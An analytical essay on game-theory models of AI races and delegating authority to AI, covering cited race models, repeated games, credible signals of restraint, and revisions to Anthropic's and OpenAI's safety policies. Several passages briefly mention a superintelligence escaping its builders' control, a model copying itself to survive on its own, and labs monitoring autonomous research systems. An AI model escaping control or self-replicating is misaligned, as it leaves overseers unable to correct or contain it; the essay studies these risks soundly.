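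The number of competitors also matters in races to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could match people at most intellectual work. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and the more firms share an industry's resources, the more of those resources go into speed. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though each expects reaching AGI to do more harm than good. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well compete and hope to win. The restrained firm in the two-firm model is in the same position when *q* is barely larger than *p*.

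Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that if one firm can convincingly commit to going slower and spending more on safety, its competitors slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. The competitors slow down because they have less to fear from a slower rival. A commitment to keep people in charge of decisions might not have that effect, since it could just as easily leave customers for the others to take.

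### Models of delegation and deployment

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, model delegation directly. In their model, firms choose what share of their tasks to move from workers to AI, and displaced workers buy less, which reduces demand for all the firms. Suppose a task costs $30 in wages or $24 with AI, so automating it saves $6. The displaced worker makes up 30% of the lost wages elsewhere and would have spent half of the remaining $21 on the industry's products, so the industry loses $10.50 in sales. A monopolist would bear that whole loss and keep the worker. With two firms, the one that automates the task bears only $5.25 of the loss, so it automates to save $6. If both automate everything, each saves $6 per task but loses $10.50 in sales.

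A firm in this model gains the same amount by automating, and does the same damage, whatever its rivals do. In the notation of the two-firm model, *g* equals *l* and *q* is twice *p*, so the conditions *pL* > *g* and (*q* − *p*)*L* > *l* are identical. If they hold, restraint is dominant. Otherwise, the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma. No level of risk produces an assurance game, so whether firms trust each other doesn't affect their choices. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas therefore dismiss promises between firms as cheap talk. In their analysis, an agreement among only some firms reduces the excess automation but doesn't end it, while a tax on each automated task, equal to the loss that falls on others, would end it.

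The result depends on displaced workers' spending not recovering. If those workers moved into better-paid jobs, automation would create demand for all firms, and firms would automate too little. Workers have often moved into better jobs eventually after past changes in technology, but displaced workers have tended to suffer large and lasting losses of earnings first.

If each delegator adds equally to the risk, an assurance game requires *pL* to lie between *g* and *l*, so a firm must lose more by falling behind than it would gain by getting ahead. Office automation may not meet that condition, since a firm that saves $6 a task saves it whatever other firms do. A market in which customers abandon the slowest firm may well meet it. An assurance game can also arise when the first delegator creates most of the danger, because a firm that holds back after that gives up business and prevents very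 little of the danger.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci's *AI Safety and Competition* (2026) studies a related decision, when to release an AI system. Each of two firms has a system that may be unsafe, and can either release it now or test it first and release it later. Releasing early gives the firm a larger market share and reveals whether the system is safe. If it is unsafe, the firm can withdraw it after paying for only part of the harm.

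Competition can push two firms to release early even when both would have earned more by waiting. Sometimes this is the only equilibrium, as in a prisoner's dilemma. In other cases it is one of several, and each firm releases early because it expects the other to, which Choi and colleagues attribute to "fear of missing out". Competition can also make firms too cautious. If their systems are similar, each firm can learn from the other's release without releasing its own, so both may wait for the other to go first.

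The two-firm model leaves out this kind of learning, which gives organisations another reason to hold back. A bank can let a competitor be the first to hand its lending decisions to AI and see how many of the loans go bad. But this reason for waiting disappears once the competitor's results look good. Waiting also doesn't protect against a failure that takes years to appear, or one that ruins the firms that were watching.

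### Races to build more capable AI

Most published models concern pacing, not authority, but they are still useful evidence about whether competitors can hold back from something both profitable and dangerous. Their results differ largely because they make different assumptions about how bad a disaster would be compared with losing.

The line of work began with *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016), which models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability drawn at random from between zero and a maximum, *μ*, and chooses a level of safety between zero and one. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster. An "enmity" level, *e*, measures how much each team would hate to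 see another succeed, from zero (indifference) to one (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

If no team knows anyone's ability, including its own, each of *n* teams chooses a safety level of *μ*/(*en*), or complete safety if that figure exceeds one. With *μ* and the enmity *e* both equal to one, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Halving the enmity removes the risk for two teams and reduces it to 60% for five. In this example, letting two teams with an enmity of one see each other's abilities raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%, because the leader chooses a lower safety level when it knows the other team is close behind. So openness, which builds trust in an assurance game, can speed up a race if it shows how close the competitors are but not whether they are holding back.

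A team in this model never considers disaster worse than a hated rival's victory, which leaves it with little reason to hold back. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, allow the cost of disaster to take any size. Two countries choose between normal and accelerated development. The country that reaches AGI first receives *A* and the other receives *B*. Each has an even chance if both choose the same speed, but a country that keeps to normal speed while the other accelerates has a smaller chance, *x*. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c*. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

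(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

and in an assurance game if *c* is larger. Suppose the winner gets 100, the loser gets 20 and *x* is 30%. Accelerating alone then brings an expected gain of 16, so the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the shared cost is below 16 and in an assurance game if it is above. Despite the report's title, either is possible. One accelerating country is enough to impose the whole cost, so a second adds no danger, and *q* equals *p*. As a result, no cost is high enough to make a country hold back against a rival that has accelerated. Abraham and colleagues note that the result could change if two accelerating countries created more risk than one, or if the countries disagreed about the danger. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also from RAND, adds risks that accumulate over time and finds that they could create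 the conditions for cooperation.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the race to superintelligence must be an assurance game, or trust dilemma. The case for racing is that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. They reply that, if so, rivals have reason to attack the project before it succeeds. A system able to defeat a superpower's army could also destroy the state that built it if it escaped control, and even under control it would give a few people enough power to overthrow their own government. A state that understood this would rather have nobody build superintelligence than win the race.

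They assume that states want above all to survive and do not seek supremacy for its own sake. On that assumption, *g* is small and *l* is enormous, which produces a trust dilemma. A government that did want supremacy would weigh a large prize against the danger, like the firm with *g* at 40. They also assume that states can become confident enough in each other to hold back. In one of their own examples, a little doubt is enough to undo restraint. The United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If it considers the two outcomes equally fatal, it builds. It would hold back only if it put the chance of a Chinese project below 10%.

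*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates how bad a disaster has to be before states will choose a moratorium. In its model, two states each pause or race, and a racing state that wins has a 15% chance of causing a disaster. Suppose the states are equally capable, are fairly sure superintelligence can be built and expect the loser to get nothing. By the paper's formulas, pausing is then the best reply to a pause if a disaster is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Pausing is the best reply to racing only if a disaster is at least 8.9 times as bad. Between those figures, the states are in an assurance game, where each does best to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of winning, the figures fall to 0.8 and 5.9.

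When one state is well ahead, the model can also produce an outcome in which the leader pauses because it is likely to win anyway and fears disaster, while the laggard races because cutting corners is its only chance. Roussel and colleagues emphasise that perceived danger drives these choices and argue that this perception is growing. Their evidence includes opinion polls, the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park and President Biden's executive order on AI safety of the same year. But President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so official concern has not risen consistently. Polls also measure public fears, which may differ from the concerns a government will act on.

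*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms deciding when to stop developing AI as the danger grows. Suppose a year of progress raises a firm's profit by 5%, and a firm level with its rival would gain another 5% by taking some of the rival's market share. If the firms decided together, both would stop when the risk of disaster reached 5% a year, since customers they take from each other add nothing to their joint profit. Competition can keep them going until the risk reaches 10%. Beyond that point, each wants to stop if the other does, and the race ends there if each can see at once that the other has stopped.

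The race may not end if each firm suspects that the other would never stop, whatever the danger. Fudenberg and Koh find that every equilibrium ends in disaster when trust is low. With moderate trust, the firms may stop at once or race until disaster. With high trust, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever. The danger and the profits are the same in all three cases, so the outcomes differ because of how much the firms trust each other.

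### Which decisions fit which game

Results about developing AI do not necessarily apply to giving it authority. Katzke and Futerman are hopeful about an agreement on superintelligence partly because building it would require huge data centres that other states could see. They expect agreements on AI in general to fail because its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. Giving an existing system more authority requires no construction and may take only a change of settings. Delegation can also proceed in small steps that each barely change the shared risk, while most of the race models include only a single choice between stopping and going ahead.

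It also matters which decision an organisation hands over. A mistaken payment seldom harms anyone beyond the two parties to it, so competing suppliers have almost no reason to keep their clerks except to avoid their own losses. An automated missile launch could destroy both sides. If that loss is 10,000 times as large as the gain from automating first, a 0.01% chance of it is enough to make restraint the best reply to restraint. But a government that fears losing its missiles in a surprise attack also has an enormous *l*, so it may keep people in charge only if it is almost certain that its rival has done so too.

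## Can restraint last if one defection can win for good?

Every working day, competing suppliers decide how to approve payments, and each can respond to the other's earlier choices. A supplier that drops its clerks may win customers for a few months, then spend years competing with a rival that has dropped its clerks too. Repeated dealings can therefore keep selfish actors restrained even in a prisoner's dilemma. But the threat of punishment works only if the defector will still be vulnerable when it is punished.

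### How repetition sustains restraint

Suppose the firms repeatedly play a prisoner's dilemma in which each earns 10 if both hold back, 12 if it delegates alone and 7 if both delegate. Each follows a rule called *grim trigger*, under which it holds back until the other firm delegates, then delegates for ever.

How well this works depends on how much the firms care about later rounds. A firm's *discount factor*, *δ*, is what one unit of next round's earnings is worth to it now. At 0.9, a payoff of 10 next round is worth 9 today. *δ* can also represent the chance that there will be a next round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that which interpretation is used makes little mathematical difference.

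A defector earns 12 once and 7 in every later round, which is worth as much as a steady 12(1 − *δ*) + 7*δ* per round. Holding back is at least as good if

10 ≥ 12(1 − *δ*) + 7*δ*

or *δ* ≥ 0.4. Defecting brings in 2 extra units now and loses 3 in each later round, so only a very impatient firm would do it.

People in laboratory experiments behave roughly as this theory predicts. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó compared prisoner's dilemmas of fixed length with ones in which chance determined whether the game continued. The prospect of further rounds significantly reduced opportunistic play.

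The fixed length matters because a known ending undermines the threat of punishment. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so both players defect in it. They then have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that cooperation can break down even without a definite last round, if both players can work out when the chance of continuing will become too small for punishment to matter. AI companies that all expected one breakthrough to settle their contest by a particular year would be in much the same position.

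### What detection lag does

Now suppose that a firm discovers its rival's defection only after *k* rounds. The defector earns 12 in each of those rounds before its earnings drop to 7, and restraint holds only if

*δ*^*k* ≥ 0.4

For restraint to last, the discount factor must be at least about 0.80 with a lag of four rounds and about 0.93 with a lag of 12. A firm that values next quarter's earnings at 95% of this quarter's would hold back if its rival could catch it within 17 quarters. Restraint can therefore survive quite long lags if firms have ordinary commercial patience, as long as the defector gains only 2 a round in the meantime.

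Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, derived an equivalent condition for agreements between states. He points out that if a state could detect and answer a violation instantly, its rival would gain nothing by cheating. But he also found that patience delays agreement, because states that expect to live with the terms for a long time have more reason to hold out for better ones. In his model, halving the rate at which states discount the future doubles the expected delay before they agree. Companies would face this problem when choosing which decisions to reserve for people, since a company that sells coding agents would want to reserve different decisions from one that sells payment software.

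Cooperation can last even if some players are slow to notice a defection. *Delayed Perfect Monitoring in Repeated Games* (Kinateder, 2009) considers three players who each earn 3 while all cooperate. A lone defector earns 4, then 2 once one of the others responds, and 1 once everyone defects. If both of the others see the defection at once, cooperation requires a discount factor of at least one third. If one of them sees it a round late, the requirement rises to 0.414. It never exceeds one half, however late the slower player is, because the quicker player's response alone reduces the defector's payoff to less than it would earn by cooperating. But with only two players, the required discount factor approaches one as the lag grows.

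Information may also arrive at unpredictable times. Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers (2011) show in *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags* that patient players can still cooperate by waiting to respond until late information has had time to reach everyone.

### A win that ends the game

All these results assume that punishment eventually reaches the defector. A *decisive advantage* is a lead so large that rivals can no longer catch up or retaliate. Suppose a firm that defects has a probability *w* of gaining such a lead, after which it earns 30 in every round. Otherwise its rival punishes it as before and it earns 7. Even a firm that cares about the future as much as the present will hold back only if

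10 ≥ 30*w* + 7(1 − *w*)

which means that *w* must be no more than 3/23, or about 13%. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a lag of one round, the limit is 12%, and at 0.5 it is only 4%. More patience brings the limit closer to 13% but can't raise it any further.

Above about 22%, a firm gains more by defecting the more it values the future, because the defector's average earnings after the first round exceed the 12 it got in that round. Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996), in *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, found a similar effect in a model of conflict. The waste caused by conflict grew with how much the parties valued the future, how fast their resources could expand, and how effective conflict was.

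The 13% limit depends on the payoffs for successful and failed defection. If the winner earned 100 a round, a 3.2% chance of winning would be enough to end restraint. If a failed defector earned nothing instead of 7, the limit would rise to one in three.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, model the same temptation for two states that have agreed to limit AI. The guarantees in the title are devices built into AI chips that could show how the chips are used or restrict their use. The agreement covers both developing and deploying AI, so it is only partly about authority. In their model, once one state catches the other cheating, both abandon the agreement and race.

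Their model has four quantities. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each state, and winning the race safely is worth *U(W)*. *P(doom)* is the probability that the race ends in catastrophe, and *P(W|D)* is the probability that the state that defected first wins. Losing the race is worth nothing, and neither is a catastrophe. The agreement is stable if

*U(W)* × (1 − *P(doom)*) × *P(W|D)* < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10%, a state needs at least a 74% chance of winning before it will cheat. Fast detection makes such odds unlikely, because a state caught at once has barely any head start and its chance of winning is close to 50%. If it cheats undetected for years, its chance could be much higher.

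Fast detection isn't enough if the prize is too large. With a 50% chance of winning and a 10% risk of catastrophe, the inequality fails once winning is worth more than about 2.2 times the agreement. The 74% figure is also far above 13% because Aarne and Petrie assume a smaller prize and a much harsher penalty for failure. They acknowledge that most states would rather lose to a rival than be destroyed, and that allowing for this could make cheating more tempting.

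They also identify a weakness in chips that block violations automatically. A state that found a way around the block could pull ahead while its rivals' chips still held them back. If the chips only report violations, the rivals can respond at once, though the race that follows may be more dangerous.

### Could delegation alone win for good?

A decisive advantage seems less likely when rivals have equally capable AI systems and differ only in how much authority they give them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that very advanced AI might give a state a decisive advantage over rivals with today's systems, but perhaps not over rivals that are only slightly behind. A firm that merely delegates more to its AI has no lead in capability. Its rivals can copy it by changing their own systems' permissions, so its advantage may last little longer than they take to notice and react. To win for good,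 it would have to do something irreversible in that time.

It is hard to imagine one defection winning for good in most office work. A supplier that approves invoices faster may take some customers before its rivals catch up, but those customers can leave again. Markets where customers rarely switch are more vulnerable.

A first strike is decisive only if the victim can't strike back. An automated attack might destroy an opponent's forces before anyone on the other side could respond, but *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) stresses how many technical conditions would have to hold before a nuclear-armed rival's retaliation became tolerable. Delegating the launch decision to AI might save minutes, but it would meet few of those conditions. For example, it wouldn't reveal where the rival's submarines were.

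AI research is the most worrying exception, because giving AI systems more authority there can make them more capable. A laboratory that let its systems choose, run and approve their own experiments might improve its models faster than a rival that required a person's approval. According to *Against racing to AGI*, each system could then help create a better one, giving the laboratory a substantial lead, unless improvements became harder to find at each step. No one knows whether they would. The laboratory would also be delegating internally, where rivals may not detect it for a long time. The repeated game therefore supports Amodei's suggestion that AI autonomy in this work may need limits.

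### Small steps that never trigger retaliation

Grim trigger treats every defection alike, but authority can shift gradually. Suppose one of two restrained suppliers removes its clerks' powers in ten equal steps. Each step raises its earnings by 0.2 a round, from 10 to 12 in total, and lowers its rival's by 0.8, from 10 to 2. After three steps the rival earns 7.6, which is still more than the 7 it would get if it carried out its threat and both delegated fully. Retaliation would leave the rival better off only from the fourth step, when its earnings drop to 6.8. The first supplier can foresee this, so it has little reason to believe the threat before then.

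A milder response is easier to believe. The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two computer tournaments of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, published in the early 1980s, and *tit for tat* won both. It cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move. A supplier could similarly answer a rival's small increase in delegation with one of its own. But if neither reverses its increase, each exchange moves both closer to full delegation. Tit for tat also doesn't always do well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that it came 14th of 50 when researchers repeated Axelrod's tournament two decades later.

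Small steps are also ambiguous. An actor that retaliates against every suspicious change will sometimes end an agreement by mistake, while one that waits for proof will let real violations pass. Aarne and Petrie concede that their model ignores this range of behaviour, from refusing an inspection to deploying an unverified system, but expect their main findings to hold. That expectation is more plausible for a secret data centre, which either exists or doesn't, than for an approval threshold. A rule with no adjustable number, such as "a person approves every strike", would be harder to weaken gradually, though it would not prevent secret defection.

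### The least cautious actor decides

Restraint can also fail among actors who want the best for everyone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group in which any member can take an action that affects all of them. Each member estimates the action's value to the common good and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. The estimates contain random errors, so whether the action is taken depends on the member who errs most in its favour.

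If each of *N* members has a probability *p* of wrongly judging a harmful action to be good, and they err independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Suppose the action's true value is −1 and the typical error (standard deviation) in each member's estimate is 1. Each member then has about a 16% chance of wrongly judging the action worthwhile. The chance that at least one member acts is about 50% with four members, 58% with five and 97% with 20. With AI, 19 governments could correctly decide that automating their response to missile warnings is too dangerous, while the 20th sincerely disagrees.

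Members who understand the problem can compensate by demanding stronger evidence before they act. A member should ask what the action is likely to be worth if everyone else has judged it harmful, because its own decision matters only in that case. In one version of the model, a member of a pair should act only if it estimates the action's value at 0.54 or more, and in a group of four the threshold rises to 1. Bostrom and colleagues call the general rule a *principle of conformity*.

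The formula probably overstates the danger for AI companies. They read the same research and hire from one another, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. Delegation is also easier to undo than many of the actions in the paper, such as publishing a weapon design. But a company that profits by delegating has a reason to overestimate the value of doing so.

The principle is open to dispute. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support it. People who defied a consensus have sometimes been right. The same mathematics applies when any one member can block an action. If a treaty to keep people in charge of nuclear launch needed every nuclear power to ratify it, the government that most underestimated its value could block it.

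### Fear of a rival's defection

An actor may also defect because it expects someone else to. Repetition normally reduces this fear, because a firm that trusts the wrong rival loses heavily for only one round before it responds. Suppose a firm with a discount factor of 0.9 chooses between grim trigger and delegating from the start. The payoffs are again 10, 12 and 7, and a firm that restrains itself alone gets 2. The firm does better with grim trigger if it thinks there is at least a 17% chance that its rival has chosen the same.

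If a lone defector also has a 10% chance of winning for good, after which the loser earns nothing, a firm that is certain its rival will hold back will still hold back too. But the minimum confidence it needs in its rival's restraint rises from 17% to 72%. A firm that has no idea what its rival will do, and so puts the odds at 50%, would hold back in the original game but delegate in this one.

States that fear falling behind can respond with force. *Against racing to AGI* predicts that they will consider sabotage and even missile strikes. The political scientist Tingley describes the underlying difficulty as a commitment problem, in which a state that is growing stronger can't credibly promise not to exploit its strength later. A rival that values the future more has more reason to fight now, before the balance shifts.

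Competition over AI capability can lead states to give AI more authority. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that the mere possibility of a decisive win could set off an arms race, which would probably encourage states to automate nuclear decisions. A government might then give up human control of its missiles because it feared a rival's research programme, even if the rival had not delegated any decisions to AI.

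### Which signals of restraint work

A state that is pulling ahead can try to calm these fears by showing that it won't exploit its lead. Patell and Guest examine how the United States might do so if it expected to gain a decisive advantage through AI. They consider a promise not to threaten other countries' survival, which differs from both pacing and a limit on what AI may decide. But any promise of restraint is hard to trust, because an actor that intends to break it also has good reason to make it.

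In their four games, State A is either restrained or aggressive, and only A knows which. A sends a signal that lowers its own payoff, and State B then decides whether to attack before A becomes too strong. If B waits, A gains the advantage and chooses whether to use it. Each side loses *c* in a war, and B loses more than that if A dominates it. An aggressive A gains *V* by dominating B, and a restrained A gains nothing. The games differ only in when A takes the loss from its signal.

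| Signal | When A pays | Example for a supplier that promises to keep its clerks | Can it make the promise credible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Buying an expensive approval system | No |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Paying clerks for years, even if they check nothing | No |
| Tying hands | Later, only if it breaks the promise | A contract with a penalty for dropping the clerks | Yes, if the penalty is at least *V* |
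| Reducible cost | Now, with repayment if it keeps the promise | A deposit held by a third party | Yes, if the deposit is at least *V* |

Suppose war costs 20 and domination is worth 100 to an aggressive A. An aggressive A would pay a sunk cost of up to 120 to avoid the war and dominate B later. A restrained A would pay at most 20, because it gains only by avoiding the war. Any cost high enough to deter an aggressive A would therefore also deter a restrained one. Once A has paid, the money is gone whether or not it attacks, so the payment doesn't affect that decision. Instalment costs fail for the same reason.

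A penalty of 100 for breaking the promise does change that later decision, since even an aggressive A then gains nothing by dominating B. A restrained A never incurs the penalty. B can therefore rely on the promise without knowing which kind of state it faces.

This makes reassurance far easier in ordinary competition than when a decisive win is possible. If a supplier gains 2 a round by secretly dropping its clerks, and its rival would notice within four rounds, it can gain at most 8 before discovery. A deposit of 8, less than one round's normal earnings, would cancel that gain. If defection were certain to raise the supplier's earnings from 10 to 30 permanently, then at a discount factor of 0.9 the deposit would have to be about 200, or 20 rounds' earnings.

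A victorious state might also escape the penalty. Patell and Guest doubt that voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an enemy, or that other countries could punish a state that had become more powerful than them. One of their more speculative ideas is to keep many of America's AI chips in a country the United States doesn't control. Americans could use the chips remotely, but the host could destroy them if the United States broke its word. The United States could then escape the penalty only by overpowering its adversary and the host at the same time.

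Governments also change, so a restrained A may later turn aggressive. If B would lose 20 from war and 200 from domination, it will attack once it sees more than a 10% chance that this will happen and that no penalty will stop A. Uncertainty about whether A would gain a decisive advantage can also help. If B thought A had a 30% chance of gaining one and a 30% chance of then using it, the combined risk would be 9%, just low enough for B to wait.

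Patell and Guest also consider making exploitation impossible instead of discouraging it, for example with weapons that can fire only after an enemy attack. Rivals would need to know that nobody could alter these weapons or trigger them without a real attack, and that the state holding them had no unrestricted weapons.

A simpler proposal would require the president to consult Congress before a first strike, but its wording could leave out attacks it was meant to cover. A 2014 bill on war powers defined a significant conflict as a combat operation involving members of the armed forces that lasts, or that the president expects to last, more than a week. An attack by AI-directed weapons might involve no service members and be over in an hour.

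## Do one company's limits survive when others will not share them?

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published a new version of its main safety policy, which no longer promised to stop developing AI whenever its safeguards fell behind. One reason it gave was that rivals might carry on without it. The same day, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the company to drop its ban on using Claude models for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic refused and lost the government's business.

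The safety policy is mainly about pacing, so it is evidence only of whether one company can hold back when others might not. The weapons ban directly limits AI authority, because a fully autonomous weapon attacks without a person approving the target. The surveillance ban mostly limits how AI is used, since officials could approve every step of a mass surveillance programme.

### The promise to pause

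Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into "AI Safety Levels" and required stricter ones as models gained more dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

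Anthropic could revise this promise whenever it liked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, notes that the policy had always said key commitments might be dropped if other developers did not follow similar ones. The post also concedes that readers could easily have got the impression that the company was binding itself irrevocably. In Patell and Guest's terms, Anthropic had not tied its hands, because breaking the promise would harm only its reputation.

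The policy had already changed several times by 2026. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records these revisions:

- In October 2024, the company allowed six months of improvements to a model between full assessments, up from three. It also downgraded one danger sign, a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own, from a trigger for stricter safeguards to a prompt for more testing.
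- In March 2025, it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before its models reached the level below.
- In May 2025, it decided that its third-level security standard did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It began applying third-level safeguards the same month.

Anthropic gave a reason for each change and mentioned no competitor in any of them. For example, it argued that the few employees who could steal a model added little to the danger that the third level addressed. A company revising its own rules can weaken them in small steps even without pressure from competitors, and outsiders have trouble telling whether a change fixes a real problem or just suits the company.

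### What version 3.0 removed and kept

Anthropic's old Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaces that commitment with two lists. The first contains safeguards that Anthropic plans to adopt regardless of what its rivals do. The second contains stricter safeguards that it recommends for the whole industry but says it cannot commit to following alone.

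Anthropic kept its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, but replaced the detailed lists of controls for future safety levels with a statement that a developer should make "a strong argument" that its systems are safe. It also required itself to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, submit some of those reports to outside reviewers, and maintain a public list of safety goals, which it describes as targets rather than hard commitments.

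The company met one of these goals before its target date of January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that by October 2026 it had built an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons safeguards, and had compared the system's findings with those of the outsiders it pays to look for such flaws. But this goal required research rather than restraint, so the company gave up nothing that its rivals could take.

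Automated AI research, where delegation could bring a lasting lead, gets similar treatment. The industry list calls for restrictions and monitoring inside each laboratory for systems that could replace the company's researchers. Anthropic itself plans to log all its critical development work and have AI search the logs for problems. Its policy doesn't forbid letting models carry out large-scale research with full autonomy, but if the company does so, it must describe the risks in a report.

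### The appendix on competitors

An appendix sets out when rivals' behaviour would require Anthropic to hold back. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, describes three scenarios.

| Scenario | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and deployment until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
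| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument for safety | Match or exceed those competitors' safeguards, and delay until it does |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Anthropic's policy says that the delay in the first commitment applies "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Suppose Anthropic were nine months ahead and needed a year to make a model safe. The commitment would lapse once a rival drew close, perhaps after seven months, with five months of work left.

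The second is the strategy of a player in an assurance game, who exercises restraint if the others do. But it requires strong evidence about all the relevant competitors, so one secretive company is enough to make it unworkable.

A close race against a rival whose safeguards are weak or unknown falls between these two scenarios. The appendix requires no delay in this case, although the models of racing in earlier sections predict that the pressure to cut corners is greatest here. Anthropic added in April 2026 that it might still pause in cases that the appendix doesn't cover, and that it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. That leaves the decision to the company's judgement at the time.

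The commitments to delay also depend on the definition of "highly capable". In February, a model qualified if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Since July, a model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has roughly doubled in speed and automated research is a plausible cause. Anthropic specified that a speed-up from AI would not count if other factors cancelled it out and the overall pace of progress stayed the same. AI could therefore do a large share of the company's research without triggering either commitment.

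### Would a lone pause have helped?

Critics called the rewrite a broken promise, and *Time* magazine reported in a headline that Anthropic had dropped its flagship safety pledge. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told the magazine that Anthropic wouldn't help anyone by stopping training models, and that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could build gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

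The new policy makes Kaplan's argument at greater length. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. The policy adds that this situation "has not yet arisen", which means Anthropic withdrew the promise before any rival had tested it.

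Competition was only part of the explanation. Anthropic (2026) gave two other reasons in its announcement. The first was that tests for dangerous abilities had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high. By the time a longer laboratory trial finished, more powerful models were available. The second reason was that governments had done less than Anthropic hoped. The higher safety levels might have required protection against the most capable state hackers, which RAND considers currently impossible. So a company that kept the old promise might have had to stop for a long time, and might not have been able to show anyone else why.

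The two-firm model supports the argument about a lone pause when one more developer adds little to the risk. But every developer can make the same argument. If five companies each contribute two percentage points of a 10% risk of disaster, each can correctly say that pausing alone would leave an 8% risk. All five then continue, although they could have removed the risk by pausing together.

Anthropic's version adds that a careful developer at the frontier makes the others safer, so its absence would do harm. The company can point to some evidence, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its original one, and California, New York and the European Union later began to require developers to publish such policies. Rivals copied the form of the policy, but these examples do not show that any of them would have stopped when its safeguards fell behind,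 which is the commitment Anthropic withdrew.

A credible promise to slow down might have slowed Anthropic's rivals, as it does in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, but its 2023 promise was probably too easy to revise to have much effect on them. By withdrawing it, Anthropic may have lost less influence over its rivals than its critics suggest, but more credibility for any future promise.

Nine months later, on 30 November 2026, Anthropic nevertheless paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, put the delay at six weeks and wrote that Amodei might extend it if he was not satisfied by January. The delay was meant to strengthen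 safeguards against unauthorised hacking.

A company can evidently hold back alone without having promised to. But six weeks is a short time to fall behind, and a company that pauses general release can still use its newest model internally. The 2023 promise would have been harder to keep during a pause with no known end.

### How firmly have other companies committed themselves?

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework*, lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

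OpenAI thus starts out bound and can loosen its rules if a rival behaves badly, whereas under the second scenario in Anthropic's appendix, a company takes on an obligation only once its rivals behave well. OpenAI's rule is easier to rely on while everyone is careful, but it also allows the least careful company to loosen the rules for others. If a rival released a system that refused 20% of requests for help with a weapon, while OpenAI's refused 90%, OpenAI could lower its own figure to 60% and remain much more protective than the rival. It would only have to judge that the change did not add meaningfully to the overall risk, which it could plausibly argue because the weaker system would already be available.

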